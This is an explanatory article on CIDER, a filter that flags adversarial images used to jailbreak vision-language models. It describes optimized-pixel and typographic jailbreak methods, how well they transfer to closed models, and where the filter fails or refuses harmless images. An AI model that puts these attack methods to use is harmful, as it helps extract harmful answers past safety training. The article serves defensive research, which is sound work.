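# CIDER: detecting adversarial images that jailbreak vision-language models

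## How adversarial images jailbreak vision-language models

CIDER (Cross-modality Information DEtectoR) is a filter for vision-language models, language models that take both images and text as input. It checks each incoming image for signs of hidden manipulation and blocks the request if it finds any. Yue Xu, Xiuyuan Qi, Zhan Qin and Wenjie Wang posted a first version of the paper online in July 2024 under an earlier title. The final version, *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), came out that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a large conference on language processing.

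The filter targets jailbreaks that use adversarial images. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions for violence, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a harmful answer anyway. An adversarial image is an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to change a model's behavior. The image may look like random noise or like an ordinary photograph with a faint grain.

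### From pixels to words

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder turns the image's pixels into lists of numbers that represent its contents. A projector, usually a small network, converts those lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted image with the user's text and writes an answer.

Developers rarely build all of this from scratch. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) describes a common approach, in which developers take an existing encoder and language model, train the projector to connect them, and then train the projector and the language model together. Two models can therefore share an encoder or a language model and still have quite different projectors, and this difference matters for attackers.

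The list of numbers by which an encoder represents a text or an image is its embedding. Some encoders come in pairs, one for text and one for images, whose training places a picture and a fitting caption close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

Suppose a text has the embedding (3, 4) and an image has (4, 3). Multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so dividing by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A second image with the embedding (4, −3) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so it has no similarity to the text. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. CIDER compares an image's similarity to the user's text before and after removing noise from the image.

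### Optimizing an image against a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Safety training makes refusals likely and harmful answers unlikely. The attacker looks for an image that makes a harmful answer more likely without changing the model. If q is the harmful request, y a harmful answer and x the image, the attacker tries to maximize log p(y | x, q). With access to the model's weights, the attacker can calculate which small changes to the pixels would increase this value, apply them, and repeat.

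An attacker can vary an image in far more ways than a text prompt that takes up the same space in the model's input. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the two for MiniGPT-4, an early open model. In that model, a 224-by-224-pixel image takes up as much space as 32 tokens, the word-sized units of text. Thirty-two tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow at most 10^128 combinations, while the image allows about 10^362,507. Pixel values also vary almost continuously, so an attacker can improve an image in small steps, whereas changing text means swapping whole words. The team's equivalent text attack took roughly 12 times as much computing as the image attack.

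Their main result was that a single image can weaken a model's refusals in general, so an attacker doesn't need a new image for each request. They optimized one image to make 66 derogatory sentences more probable, then paired it with unrelated requests. The model complied with many of them, including requests for instructions for murder. The effect appeared on MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, the standard open models of the time, and the attack worked even when the image had to stay close to a photograph of a panda.

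*Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) proposed a related attack called ImgJP. It optimizes the image over harmful requests paired with the answers the attacker wants, which targets compliance more directly than optimizing over derogatory sentences does. An image optimized on 25 requests also worked on 300 requests not used in the optimization. Xu and colleagues tested CIDER against both attacks, but mainly against the one from Qi and colleagues.

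### Harmful text inside the picture

An attacker can also use an image without optimizing anything. In a typographic attack, the attacker puts the harmful request in the picture as readable text and uses the accompanying message only to ask the model to respond to the picture. In FigStep, an early example, the picture shows an unfinished list and the attacker asks the model to complete it. Later versions use flowcharts or split the request across a grid of smaller pictures.

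A typographic attack needs no access to the model and should work on any model that reads text in images well, but each request needs its own image. An optimized image can serve for many requests, but making one requires access to some model's weights. Typographic images contain no optimized noise for a denoiser to remove, and their letters stay legible after denoising. Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimized images only. They describe its effectiveness against other kinds of jailbreak as uncertain and leave defenses against those to future work.

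Simple image statistics are not much help against typographic attacks either. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud et al., 2026) studied typographic and multi-picture attacks on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Harmful requests mostly failed when sent alone or with an unrelated harmless image, but succeeded substantially more often with the attack images. In the grid attack, a screen based on pixel entropy and compressed file size could not reliably tell the attack tiles from ordinary photographs.

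### Earlier defenses

When Xu and colleagues designed CIDER, most available defenses fell into two groups. The first group changed the model. For example, in 2024 Yongshuo Zong and colleagues published VLGuard, a filtered dataset for fine-tuning vision-language models to refuse harmful requests that involve images. They also found that safety training is less effective when the harmful material is in the image. Fine-tuning addresses the cause of the problem, but it requires access to the model's weights, which a company renting another firm's model does not have.

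JailGuard, from Xiaoyu Zhang and colleagues in 2023, detects attacks without changing the model. It makes several altered copies of the input, runs each through the model, and compares the answers. Jailbreaks tend to be fragile, so a small alteration can turn a harmful answer back into a refusal, while answers to a harmless question should stay much the same. JailGuard therefore treats large differences between the answers as a sign of attack.

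JailGuard is slow because the model has to write several answers before the user gets one, and longer answers lengthen the wait. It also depends on the refusals of the model it protects. If a poorly trained model complies with every altered copy, the answers agree and JailGuard has no difference to detect. This may be why its detection rate in Xu and colleagues' tests ranged from 32% to 94% depending on the underlying model. CIDER avoids both problems by examining the image before it reaches the model, without access to the model's weights or any trial answers.

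### How far adversarial images reach today

Optimized images have jailbroken models very reliably when the attacker has the model's weights. In a study of more than 40 open models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that an image optimized against a model always jailbroke that model, whether or not its language model had gone through safety training. Newer open models are still vulnerable to optimized noise. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), such noise cut the accuracy of the undefended Qwen3-VL to 28.7% on describing photographs and 37.9% on answering questions about them. These figures measure errors rather than jailbreaks, and a model that misdescribes a photograph may still refuse harmful requests. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) also concludes that current models remain vulnerable, based on an attack that works through the image encoder alone.

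Closed models are harder to attack because the attacker has to optimize the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Niu and colleagues reported in 2024 that images optimized on three versions of MiniGPT-4 did transfer to other models, succeeding 59% of the time on MiniGPT-v2 and mPLUG-Owl2, 33% on InstructBLIP and 28% on LLaVA.

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer a few months later, even for images that jailbroke eight models at once. Sharing an encoder or a language model with the attacked model made no difference. Images did transfer partially between models that started from identical parts and differed only in some extra training data. They raised the rate of harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Optimizing on eight models closely related to a target brought the rate near its ceiling for most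 targets. This suggests that the closed products most at risk are those made by lightly retraining a public model, because an attacker can obtain closely related models.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They consider a model that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w turns that representation into an output. A second model can compute the same function from a rotated representation if its w is rotated to match. Any change to the input then affects both models equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to both representations instead, the first output moves by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If the rotation is random, the two outputs move in the same direction only half the time. For the δ most damaging to the first model, the average size of the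 effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. At 4,096 dimensions, that is a little over 1%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that adversarial images transfer poorly because each model's projector converts images in its own way, so an image affects the language model more like a nudge to its internal representations than like an ordinary input. Consistent with this, no two of the models they compared represented the same images similarly after the projector. When they skipped the projector and optimized the converted image directly against the language model, the attack did transfer. Text jailbreaks also transferred between models of the same family, though success on new models ranged from 0 to 100%. They accept that the internal representations of real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they studied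 only models with a separate projector, so the account may not hold for models that process images and text together from the start.

More recent attacks transfer better, though the gain on commercial models is modest. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a new optimized image on GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, three small models that are now old. With no attack, the models gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests, a set from which the researchers had removed the worst. The new attack raised this to 32% on average, while the image made by Qi and colleagues' method lowered it to 11%. The new image may not account for the whole 12-point gain, because the attack also rewords the request. On four open models, the rewording alone worked about a quarter of the time on one standard set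 of requests, compared with 58% when the image was added.

Baselines like these also make the older transfer claims hard to judge. Niu and colleagues reported a 28% transfer success rate against an earlier version of LLaVA, using requests drawn from the same set, but a later version answered 21% of that set with no attack.

Changing what a model reports seeing is easier than removing its refusals. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that make a model describe one picture as if it were another. The strongest existing method succeeded about 62% of the time across six recent open models that were not used to optimize the images, and their improvement raised that rate by 7.4 points. It also added 4.4 points to the success rate of the strongest version of that attack on three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Optimized noise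 can therefore still affect closed models of late 2026, but these tests give little evidence about whether it can make them answer harmful requests.

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison on recent closed models. It tests six commercial models with 1,100 attacks of each type, all built on open models. BAP alters both the image and the wording of the request. The other three attack types in the table put text in the picture: MML disguises it, FC-Attack lays it out as a flowchart, and CS-DJ spreads it over a grid of pictures.

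| Attack success rate (%) | BAP | MML | FC-Attack | CS-DJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 76 | 61 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 85 | 71 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 56 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 3 | 63 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 15 | 67 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 43 | 37 | 66 |

An automated judge scored the answers, and Gallivanone and colleagues warn that many "successes" are long replies with some harmful content, so comparing columns is safer than relying on any single figure. CS-DJ beat BAP on every model, and the other two typographic attacks usually did too, though MML was a clear exception on the two newest Claude models. Because BAP also changes the wording, its column doesn't show how much the image contributed. An attacker who wants a harmful answer from a closed model would probably do better with readable text in an image than with optimized pixels, and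 CIDER doesn't try to catch readable text. A filter like CIDER is easiest to justify when the attacker can obtain the weights of the model or a closely related one, but someone else runs the model and controls its inputs.

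## How CIDER scores an image and decides

CIDER is based on the hypothesis that when an attacker optimizes an image to make harmful answers more likely, the image's embedding also moves closer to the embeddings of harmful requests. Xu and colleagues tested this in a small pilot experiment and used the results in designing the filter's score.

### The pilot experiment

The team took 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set for jailbreaks. They paired each request with five adversarial images from Qi and colleagues' attack and five photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labeled pictures. This gave 200 adversarial pairs and 200 clean ones. They computed embeddings with LLaVA-v1.5-7B's encoders and measured the cosine similarity within each pair.

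For almost every request, the adversarial images were closer to the text than the clean photographs were. Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial images carry harmful information from the requests. But every text in the experiment was harmful, so it can't show whether the adversarial images are closer to harmful text in particular or to text in general. Qi and colleagues' attack optimizes its images on derogatory sentences, not on HarmBench requests, so any meaning the images share with the requests must be fairly broad.

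A filter can't use this gap directly, because it receives only one image and has no clean version to compare it with. A fixed cutoff on the raw similarity works poorly, since similarity varies a lot between requests. Suppose one request scores 0.10 with a clean photograph and 0.13 with an adversarial image, while another scores 0.15 and 0.18. The adversarial image scores higher both times, but no single cutoff works for both requests, because the second request's clean score is higher than the first's adversarial score.

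The team ran each image through 350 iterations of denoising and measured its similarity to the request every 50 iterations. The similarity fell steadily for adversarial images and changed less for clean photographs. However, many of the jailbreaks still worked when the team gave the model the denoised adversarial images with harmful requests.

The denoised copy can still stand in for the missing clean version. The similarity drop, which is the request's similarity to the image before denoising minus its similarity after, separated adversarial from clean images better than raw similarity did. If a request scores high with almost any picture, the subtraction largely removes that effect because both measurements use the same request.

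### What the denoiser does

CIDER's default denoiser is a diffusion model, of a kind that Alexander Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal described in 2021. To train such a model, developers take ordinary images and add random noise in known amounts:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is random noise, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. At a_t = 0.81, for example, the noisy image is 0.9 times the original plus about 0.44 times the noise. The network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Denoising reverses this process by repeatedly using the network to estimate the noise and then removing a little of it.

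An attacker's changes to an image form fine, non-random patterns that ordinary photographs rarely contain. A denoising network trained on photographs therefore tends to remove them along with real noise. It also removes some detail, so the similarity of a clean image shifts a little too. CIDER needs a threshold because refusing every image whose similarity falls would also refuse some clean ones.

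Defenses based on diffusion models often add random noise to an image to obscure the attacker's pattern, then remove both. Xu and colleagues' published algorithm gives a denoiser an image and a number of iterations, but does not specify whether CIDER adds noise first. Standard diffusion sampling also draws new random numbers at each step. Unless the software reuses the same numbers on every run, an image close to the threshold could pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

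### From similarity drop to refusal

For each request that includes an image, CIDER works as follows:

1. Encode the user's text as t and the original image as v₀.
2. Denoise the image for 350 iterations, encoding the result every 50 iterations as v₅₀, v₁₀₀ and so on up to v₃₅₀.
3. Calculate the similarity drop at each of these checkpoints.
4. Refuse the request if any drop exceeds the threshold τ. Otherwise, send the text and the original image to the model.

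The condition for refusal is that, for at least one checkpoint k,

cos(t, v₀) − cos(t, v_k) > τ

Only the largest drop matters, so the rule amounts to comparing the original similarity with the lowest similarity after denoising. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released code subtracts in the opposite order and checks whether the lowest result falls below a threshold, which is the same rule with the signs reversed. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built on the released code and also scored images by their lowest similarity. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) used the same score in a separate reimplementation.

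The first of these accounts gives seven checkpoints and the other two give eight. The published algorithm starts its loop at zero iterations, so the extra one is probably the image before any denoising, which has a drop of zero and can't trigger a refusal.

If t̂, v̂₀ and v̂_k are the same embeddings scaled to length 1, the drop in cosine similarity equals t̂ · (v̂₀ − v̂_k), which measures how far denoising moves the image's embedding away from the text. An image can therefore change a great deal and still pass, if its embedding moves toward the text or at right angles to it. The filter will also pass any image that denoising barely changes, even if it contains a legible harmful request.

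CIDER doesn't check whether the text is harmful. If a user sends a harmful request with an ordinary photograph, CIDER will normally pass both to the model, which has to refuse the request on its own.

When CIDER refuses a request, it returns a fixed apology and the model never receives the request. If it accepts an image, it passes on the original rather than a denoised copy, so the model can still use the fine detail. Xu and colleagues also tried sending the model a denoised copy of each suspicious image instead of refusing, but this gave much weaker protection, as expected from the pilot experiment.

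### Setting the threshold

Xu and colleagues set τ by choosing how many clean images should pass. For a set of clean images paired with harmful requests, the pass rate is

r = (number of pairs with a drop below τ) / (total number of pairs)

CIDER uses r = 95%, so the filter may wrongly flag 5% of the clean pairs, or ten out of 200. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that the released code works the same way, setting τ at a percentile of the shifts measured on clean images. No single value of τ works for every setup, so an operator who changes the encoder or the denoiser has to measure the clean drops again and calculate a new threshold.

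A higher threshold lets more attacks through, while a lower one refuses more harmless images. To set the threshold, the team compared the detection rate with the false positive rate at pass rates from 80% to 100%, in steps of one percentage point, and chose 95% as a good balance. Once the pass rate is fixed, τ depends only on clean images. But the team used adversarial images to choose the pass rate, so another rate might work better against a different attack.

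Checking an image at several points during denoising makes it easier to exceed the intended false-positive rate. Suppose an operator sets τ so that a clean image has a 5% chance of exceeding it at any one checkpoint. With seven independent checkpoints, the chance of exceeding it at least once would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the checkpoints are successive versions of one image and their drops tend to be correlated, but it could still be well above 5%.

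The operator can avoid this by recording the largest drop for each clean pair and setting τ from those values. Xu and colleagues' formula for the pass rate uses only one denoised image per pair and does not specify which checkpoint it comes from, so anyone rebuilding CIDER should check this step.

The 5% limit on false positives also applies only to inputs like those used for calibration. In the pilot experiment, the clean photographs had no particular connection to the harmful requests. Ordinary users mostly ask about what is in their pictures, so their text and images may start out more similar, and denoising that blurs the subject could then reduce the similarity more. This could push the false positive rate above 5% and may partly explain why models scored about 30% lower on ordinary tasks with CIDER.

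The number of different photographs matters too. The pilot's 200 clean pairs came from only five photographs, so a single photograph that the denoiser handles badly would affect 40 pairs. A company calibrating the filter for its own service would do better with many different images and with requests like those its users send.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, an operator records the largest drop for each of 20 clean pairs. Seventeen of the drops are below 0.010, and the other three are 0.011, 0.014 and 0.026. Setting τ at 0.015 lets 19 of the 20 pairs pass, for a pass rate of 95%.

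Two requests then arrive. The first is a harmless question about a photograph of a kitchen, and the second is a harmful request with an adversarial image. CIDER gets these results:

| Denoising iterations | Kitchen: similarity | Kitchen: drop | Adversarial: similarity | Adversarial: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0 | 0.215 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.229 | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.231 | −0.001 | 0.203 | 0.012 |
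| 150 | 0.228 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.227 | 0.003 | 0.196 | 0.019 |
| 250 | 0.225 | 0.005 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| 300 | 0.224 | 0.006 | 0.191 | 0.024 |
| 350 | 0.226 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.023 |

The largest drop for the kitchen photograph is 0.006, so CIDER sends the original photograph and the question to the model. The adversarial image exceeds the threshold at 150 iterations, with a drop of 0.016, and CIDER refuses the request. The kitchen photograph starts out closer to its text than the adversarial image does, so any cutoff on raw similarity low enough to catch the attack would also have blocked the photograph.

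In this example, the operator would have to raise τ above 0.026 to avoid flagging any of the 20 clean pairs. CIDER would then miss the adversarial image, because its largest drop is 0.024.

### Whose encoder CIDER uses

Xu and colleagues describe CIDER as independent of the model it protects. In their tests, CIDER used LLaVA's encoders whether the request was meant for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 or the closed model GPT-4V. An operator can therefore replace the protected model without recalibrating CIDER. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead say the embeddings come from the target model's own encoder. The two descriptions agree when the target is LLaVA, but a closed model's encoder isn't available, so the operator has to use a different encoder.

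CIDER still scores an image with LLaVA's encoder, but the image affects the protected model through that model's own encoder and projector. If the attacker's changes strongly affect the protected model but barely affect LLaVA's encoder, the similarity drop may be too small to notice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adversarial images rarely transfer between models, so CIDER may also refuse an image that would have had no effect on the protected model. Its detection rate therefore measures how many adversarial images it flags, rather than how many successful jailbreaks it prevents.

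It is also unclear which embeddings CIDER compares. Xu and colleagues write that they used LLaVA's "image and text encoder", but LLaVA-v1.5 has no separate text encoder. It takes its image encoder from CLIP, OpenAI's matched pair of image and text encoders, and passes the user's words directly to its language model instead of using CLIP's text encoder. The phrase could therefore refer to comparing CLIP's image and text embeddings, or to a comparison made after LLaVA's projector has converted the image. The two methods would produce different similarities and need different thresholds.

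Even within CLIP, it is easy to choose the wrong embedding space. The CLIP image encoder in LLaVA-v1.5 first produces vectors of 1,024 numbers, which LLaVA passes to its projector. CLIP's final layer reduces the image to 768 numbers, and only this shorter vector is in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in an audit that their first version of CIDER had used the wrong CLIP embedding space. They corrected the code but did not rerun the tests, and they do not offer the old scores as evidence about the published method.

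## What the authors measured, and the cost to ordinary use

### Detection

For their main test, Xu and colleagues paired 160 harmful requests from HarmBench with adversarial images from Qi and colleagues' attack. CIDER flagged 79.69% of the pairs regardless of which model it protected, because it doesn't use that model to detect attacks. JailGuard, the only other defense compared, flagged 32.25% when it ran on InstructBLIP, 39.5% on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 69.5% on MiniGPT-4, 77.5% on Qwen-VL and 94% on GPT-4V.

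JailGuard is a fairly weak baseline. *MMJ-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that shares two authors with the CIDER paper, found JailGuard the least effective of the defenses compared. Xu and colleagues also don't report JailGuard's false positive rate. The comparison is incomplete without that rate, because a detector can reach any detection rate by flagging more inputs.

The paper reports 800 pairs, which would be 160 requests with five images each. But the published detection rate of 79.69% is impossible with 800 pairs, because 637 detections would give 79.63% and 638 would give 79.75%. It matches 510 detections out of 640 pairs, which is 160 requests with four images each. Seven of the eight attack success rates in the paper's comparison of denoisers also fit 640 pairs, and the eighth fits neither total. JailGuard's five rates all fit 400 or 800 pairs, but most don't fit 640, so the team may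 have tested CIDER and JailGuard on different sets.

The main result depends on four or five distinct images. CIDER would reach 510 detections if it flagged three images with all 160 requests and a fourth with only 30. The average would then be a poor guide to how well it detects a new image. The pilot experiment also used five images from this attack. If the main test reused them, the team chose the pass rate and measured detection on the same images.

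Two further tests varied the inputs. For the first, the team drew 200 questions at random from RedTeam-2k, a collection of 2,000 harmful questions from five earlier datasets, and made 800 pairs in a similar way. CIDER detected 81.37% of them, though this mostly tests new text. The second test used 800 pairs with images from ImgJP, Niu and colleagues' attack, and CIDER flagged 93.87% of them. This is better evidence that the filter generalizes, at least to another optimized attack.

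### Attack success

Xu and colleagues then measured how often the models gave harmful answers with and without CIDER, using a language model from HarmBench to judge the answers. They describe InstructBLIP's and Qwen-VL's rates of harmful answers on HarmBench without CIDER as low and show them only in a chart.

| Attack success rate (%) | HarmBench: no defense | HarmBench: CIDER | RedTeam-2k: no defense | RedTeam-2k: CIDER | ImgJP: no defense | ImgJP: CIDER |
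|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 60 | 0 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| InstructBLIP | low | 2.3 | 24.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 57 | 9.2 | 43.8 | 15.6 | 52.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-VL | low | 1.1 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 0 |

An attack succeeds only if CIDER passes the input and the model then complies. CIDER detected 80% of the pairs and, taking the total as 640, passed 130. LLaVA complied with 60% of pairs overall. At that rate, 78 attacks would have succeeded, or about 12% of the total. The attack success rate on LLaVA was 0%, so it must have refused every pair that CIDER missed.

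One possible reason is that CIDER uses LLaVA's own encoder, so an image that barely affects the encoder would be hard for CIDER to detect and would also have little effect on LLaVA. Two other results suggest that this doesn't hold in general. On ImgJP, CIDER missed about 6% of the pairs and 3.5% of all pairs succeeded against LLaVA, so LLaVA complied with more than half of the pairs CIDER missed. When the team replaced the diffusion model with a simpler denoiser but kept the encoder, the attack success rate against LLaVA on HarmBench was 8.12%. With so few images, the zero could easily come from one weak image that accounted for most of the misses.

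CIDER protected MiniGPT-4 less well than LLaVA. On HarmBench, MiniGPT-4 complied with about 59 of the 130 pairs CIDER missed, or 45%, not far below its overall rate of 57%. On RedTeam-2k, CIDER missed 149 of the 800 pairs, and MiniGPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 125 of them. That rate of 84% is nearly twice its overall rate of 44%, so CIDER was more likely to miss pairs that worked against this model. Without a defense, 350 of the attacks worked, so CIDER cut successful attacks by 64%, though it flagged 81% of the pairs. The same flags cut successful attacks on LLaVA by 94%. An operator therefore can't infer from the detection rate how well CIDER would protect another model.

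Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. On GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, adding JailGuard slightly raised the attack success rate. A filter that only refuses requests can't create harmful answers, so the increase is probably random variation between runs.

The tests also don't measure how often each model complies when the image is an ordinary photograph. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured this for the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4 in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*. The model gave harmful answers to 16 of 40 requests with a clean image and to 24 with an image from Qi and colleagues' attack. An attacker whose adversarial image keeps being refused could therefore switch to an ordinary photograph, which CIDER would normally pass, and still get an answer fairly often from a model this permissive.

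### Time

Xu and colleagues timed a single request with an answer of up to 300 tokens. The ratios below are calculated from the published times because four of the five ratios printed for CIDER are slightly off.

| Model | No defense | With CIDER | With JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 6.39 s | 7.41 s (1.16×) | 53.21 s (8.33×) |
| InstructBLIP | 5.46 s | 6.48 s (1.19×) | 47.83 s (8.76×) |
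| MiniGPT-4 | 37.00 s | 38.02 s (1.03×) | 313.78 s (8.48×) |
| Qwen-VL | 6.02 s | 7.04 s (1.17×) | 48.48 s (8.05×) |
| GPT-4V | 7.55 s | 8.57 s (1.14×) | 61.04 s (8.08×) |

CIDER adds 1.02 seconds regardless of the model and, unlike JailGuard, takes no longer when the answer is long. The extra second hardly matters for a long answer, but it would triple the wait for a yes-or-no question that a fast model answers in half a second.

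The timing also makes it unclear how many times CIDER runs its diffusion network. If each of the 350 denoising iterations were a full run, each would have to finish in under 3 milliseconds, which is very fast for this kind of network. The iteration numbers may instead mark positions in the noise schedule, with far fewer actual runs. Someone who rebuilt CIDER from the paper alone and ran the network 350 times could end up with a much slower filter.

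### Ordinary questions

To measure how CIDER affects ordinary use, the team ran the protected models on MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions about images. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1. With CIDER, overall scores fell by about 30%. Of the six skills MM-Vet covers, scores fell most for recognition, knowledge and language generation, and barely changed for reading text, spatial awareness and math.

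A 30% loss in performance is hard to reconcile with a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images. CIDER forwards accepted images unchanged, so the loss must come from refusals. If the refused questions were about as easy as the rest, CIDER refused roughly 30% of all questions, six times the intended rate.

The loss may be larger for some models. LLaVA scored 19.1 out of 100 with CIDER. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured 33.0 without a defense, so the drop would be 42%. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from separate runs.

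Xu and colleagues suspect that the cause is CIDER's strictness, since it rejects a task outright once it flags the image. That explains why each false alarm loses a whole answer, but not why there are so many false alarms. They probably occur because the team set τ on requests unrelated to the photographs, whereas MM-Vet's questions are about their pictures. This is an inference that the team didn't test.

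The pattern across skills is at least compatible with this. A question about a dog's breed has a lot in common with a photograph of the dog, and the answer may depend on fine texture that denoising removes. A question asking for the solution to a handwritten equation has less in common with its image even before denoising. But MM-Vet's images differ from the ImageNet photographs in the pilot, and that alone could have shifted the scores.

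An operator could test this inference by setting τ on harmless questions paired with their own images. If it is right, the new threshold would be higher and the false positive rate would return to about 5%. The detection rate would also fall, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell by how much. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that future work use different thresholds for different types of content.

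### A simpler denoiser

The team also tried replacing the diffusion model with non-local means, an older filter without a neural network. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of other pixels in the image, giving the most weight to those with similar surroundings. Random noise tends to cancel out in the average, while repeated textures and edges survive.

| Model | MM-Vet, diffusion | MM-Vet, non-local means | Attack success, diffusion (%) | Attack success, non-local means (%) |
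|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 19.1 | 18.9 | 0.00 | 8.12 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.7 | 11.1 | 2.34 | 2.56 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 9.06 |
| Qwen-VL | 29.2 | 27.6 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

On three of the four models, the old filter protected about as well as the diffusion model. MM-Vet scores with the filter were slightly lower throughout, by 1.3 points on average. Xu and colleagues credit the diffusion model with preserving essential details. But the protected model never receives the denoised copy, so those details can only help indirectly. If the denoiser changes a clean image less, the similarity falls less and CIDER raises fewer false alarms.

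Apart from LLaVA's zero, most of the protection seems to come from comparing similarity before and after some kind of smoothing, and the choice of denoiser seems to matter less.

### How many flags are correct

Most people who send a picture to a chatbot aren't attacking it, and this makes even a 5% false positive rate expensive. Suppose a service receives a million requests with images and 1 in 1,000 is an attack with an adversarial image. At a detection rate of 79.69%, CIDER flags about 797 of the 1,000 attacks. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 49,950. The share of flags that are correct is

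797 / (797 + 49,950) ≈ 1.6%

or about 1 flag in 64. If the false positive rate is 30%, as the MM-Vet results suggest, CIDER flags 299,700 harmless requests and only about 1 flag in 377 is correct. For half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%.

The attack rate here is invented, and a larger share of flags would be correct on a service that attackers target heavily. But at anything like this rate, a flag is very weak evidence against the person who sent the image. Suspending an account over one flag would be unreasonable, and refusing the request would usually turn away someone with a harmless question. It would be more sensible for a flag to trigger a second, slower check, which would have to run on about 5% of traffic, or 30% if ordinary questions are flagged as often as those in MM-Vet.

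### Cleaning the image instead of refusing

If refusals cause the damage, the model could instead answer from a denoised image. Xu and colleagues' variant CIDER-de does this for flagged images. It left MM-Vet scores almost unchanged, so the denoised images evidently kept enough detail for the questions, but it lost most of CIDER's protection against jailbreaks.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest a reason. They tested DiffPure, a 2022 diffusion method that adds a little random noise to an image before denoising it, and measured how often MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text in response to prompts chosen to provoke it. The rate was 34.8% with a clean image, and adversarial images raised it to between 53.6% and 67.2%, depending on how strongly the attacker could alter the pixels. DiffPure lowered the rate to about 45% at every attack strength.

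Random noise with no attacker involved also produced a rate of 44.1%. Wang and colleagues found that light use of DiffPure turns the attacker's changes into something close to random noise rather than removing them completely, and that this is enough to weaken the model's safety training. Something similar may have happened in CIDER-de, although its denoising settings were different.

They retrained the model's image encoder on noisy images, along with examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals. After retraining, MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text 53.7% of the time under attack and 13.6% of the time once DiffPure had processed the images, slightly below its 16.0% rate on clean images. DiffPure also returned LLaVA to its clean-image rate, but that rate was 43.6%. Retraining lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score by 2.7 points and did not lower MiniGPT-4's. It took about three hours on one high-end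 graphics processor, but it requires the model's weights, which CIDER was designed not to need.

DiffCAP, from Fu and colleagues, adjusts how much it cleans each image and does not change the vision-language model. It adds noise in small steps and compares the image's embedding before and after each step. When the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, the noise has probably masked the attacker's changes, so DiffCAP stops adding it and uses a diffusion model to restore the image. This takes about 1.1 seconds per image, close to CIDER's delay and about half of DiffPure's.

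In the test with 40 harmful requests, DiffCAP reduced MiniGPT-4's harmful answers from 24 to 14. The model gave 16 harmful answers with a clean image, and the difference between 14 and 16 is too small to mean much. Cleaning an image can at best return a model to its normal behavior, and MiniGPT-4 normally answered more than a third of these requests. CIDER doesn't have that limit because it refuses any request it flags, even if the model would have answered it.

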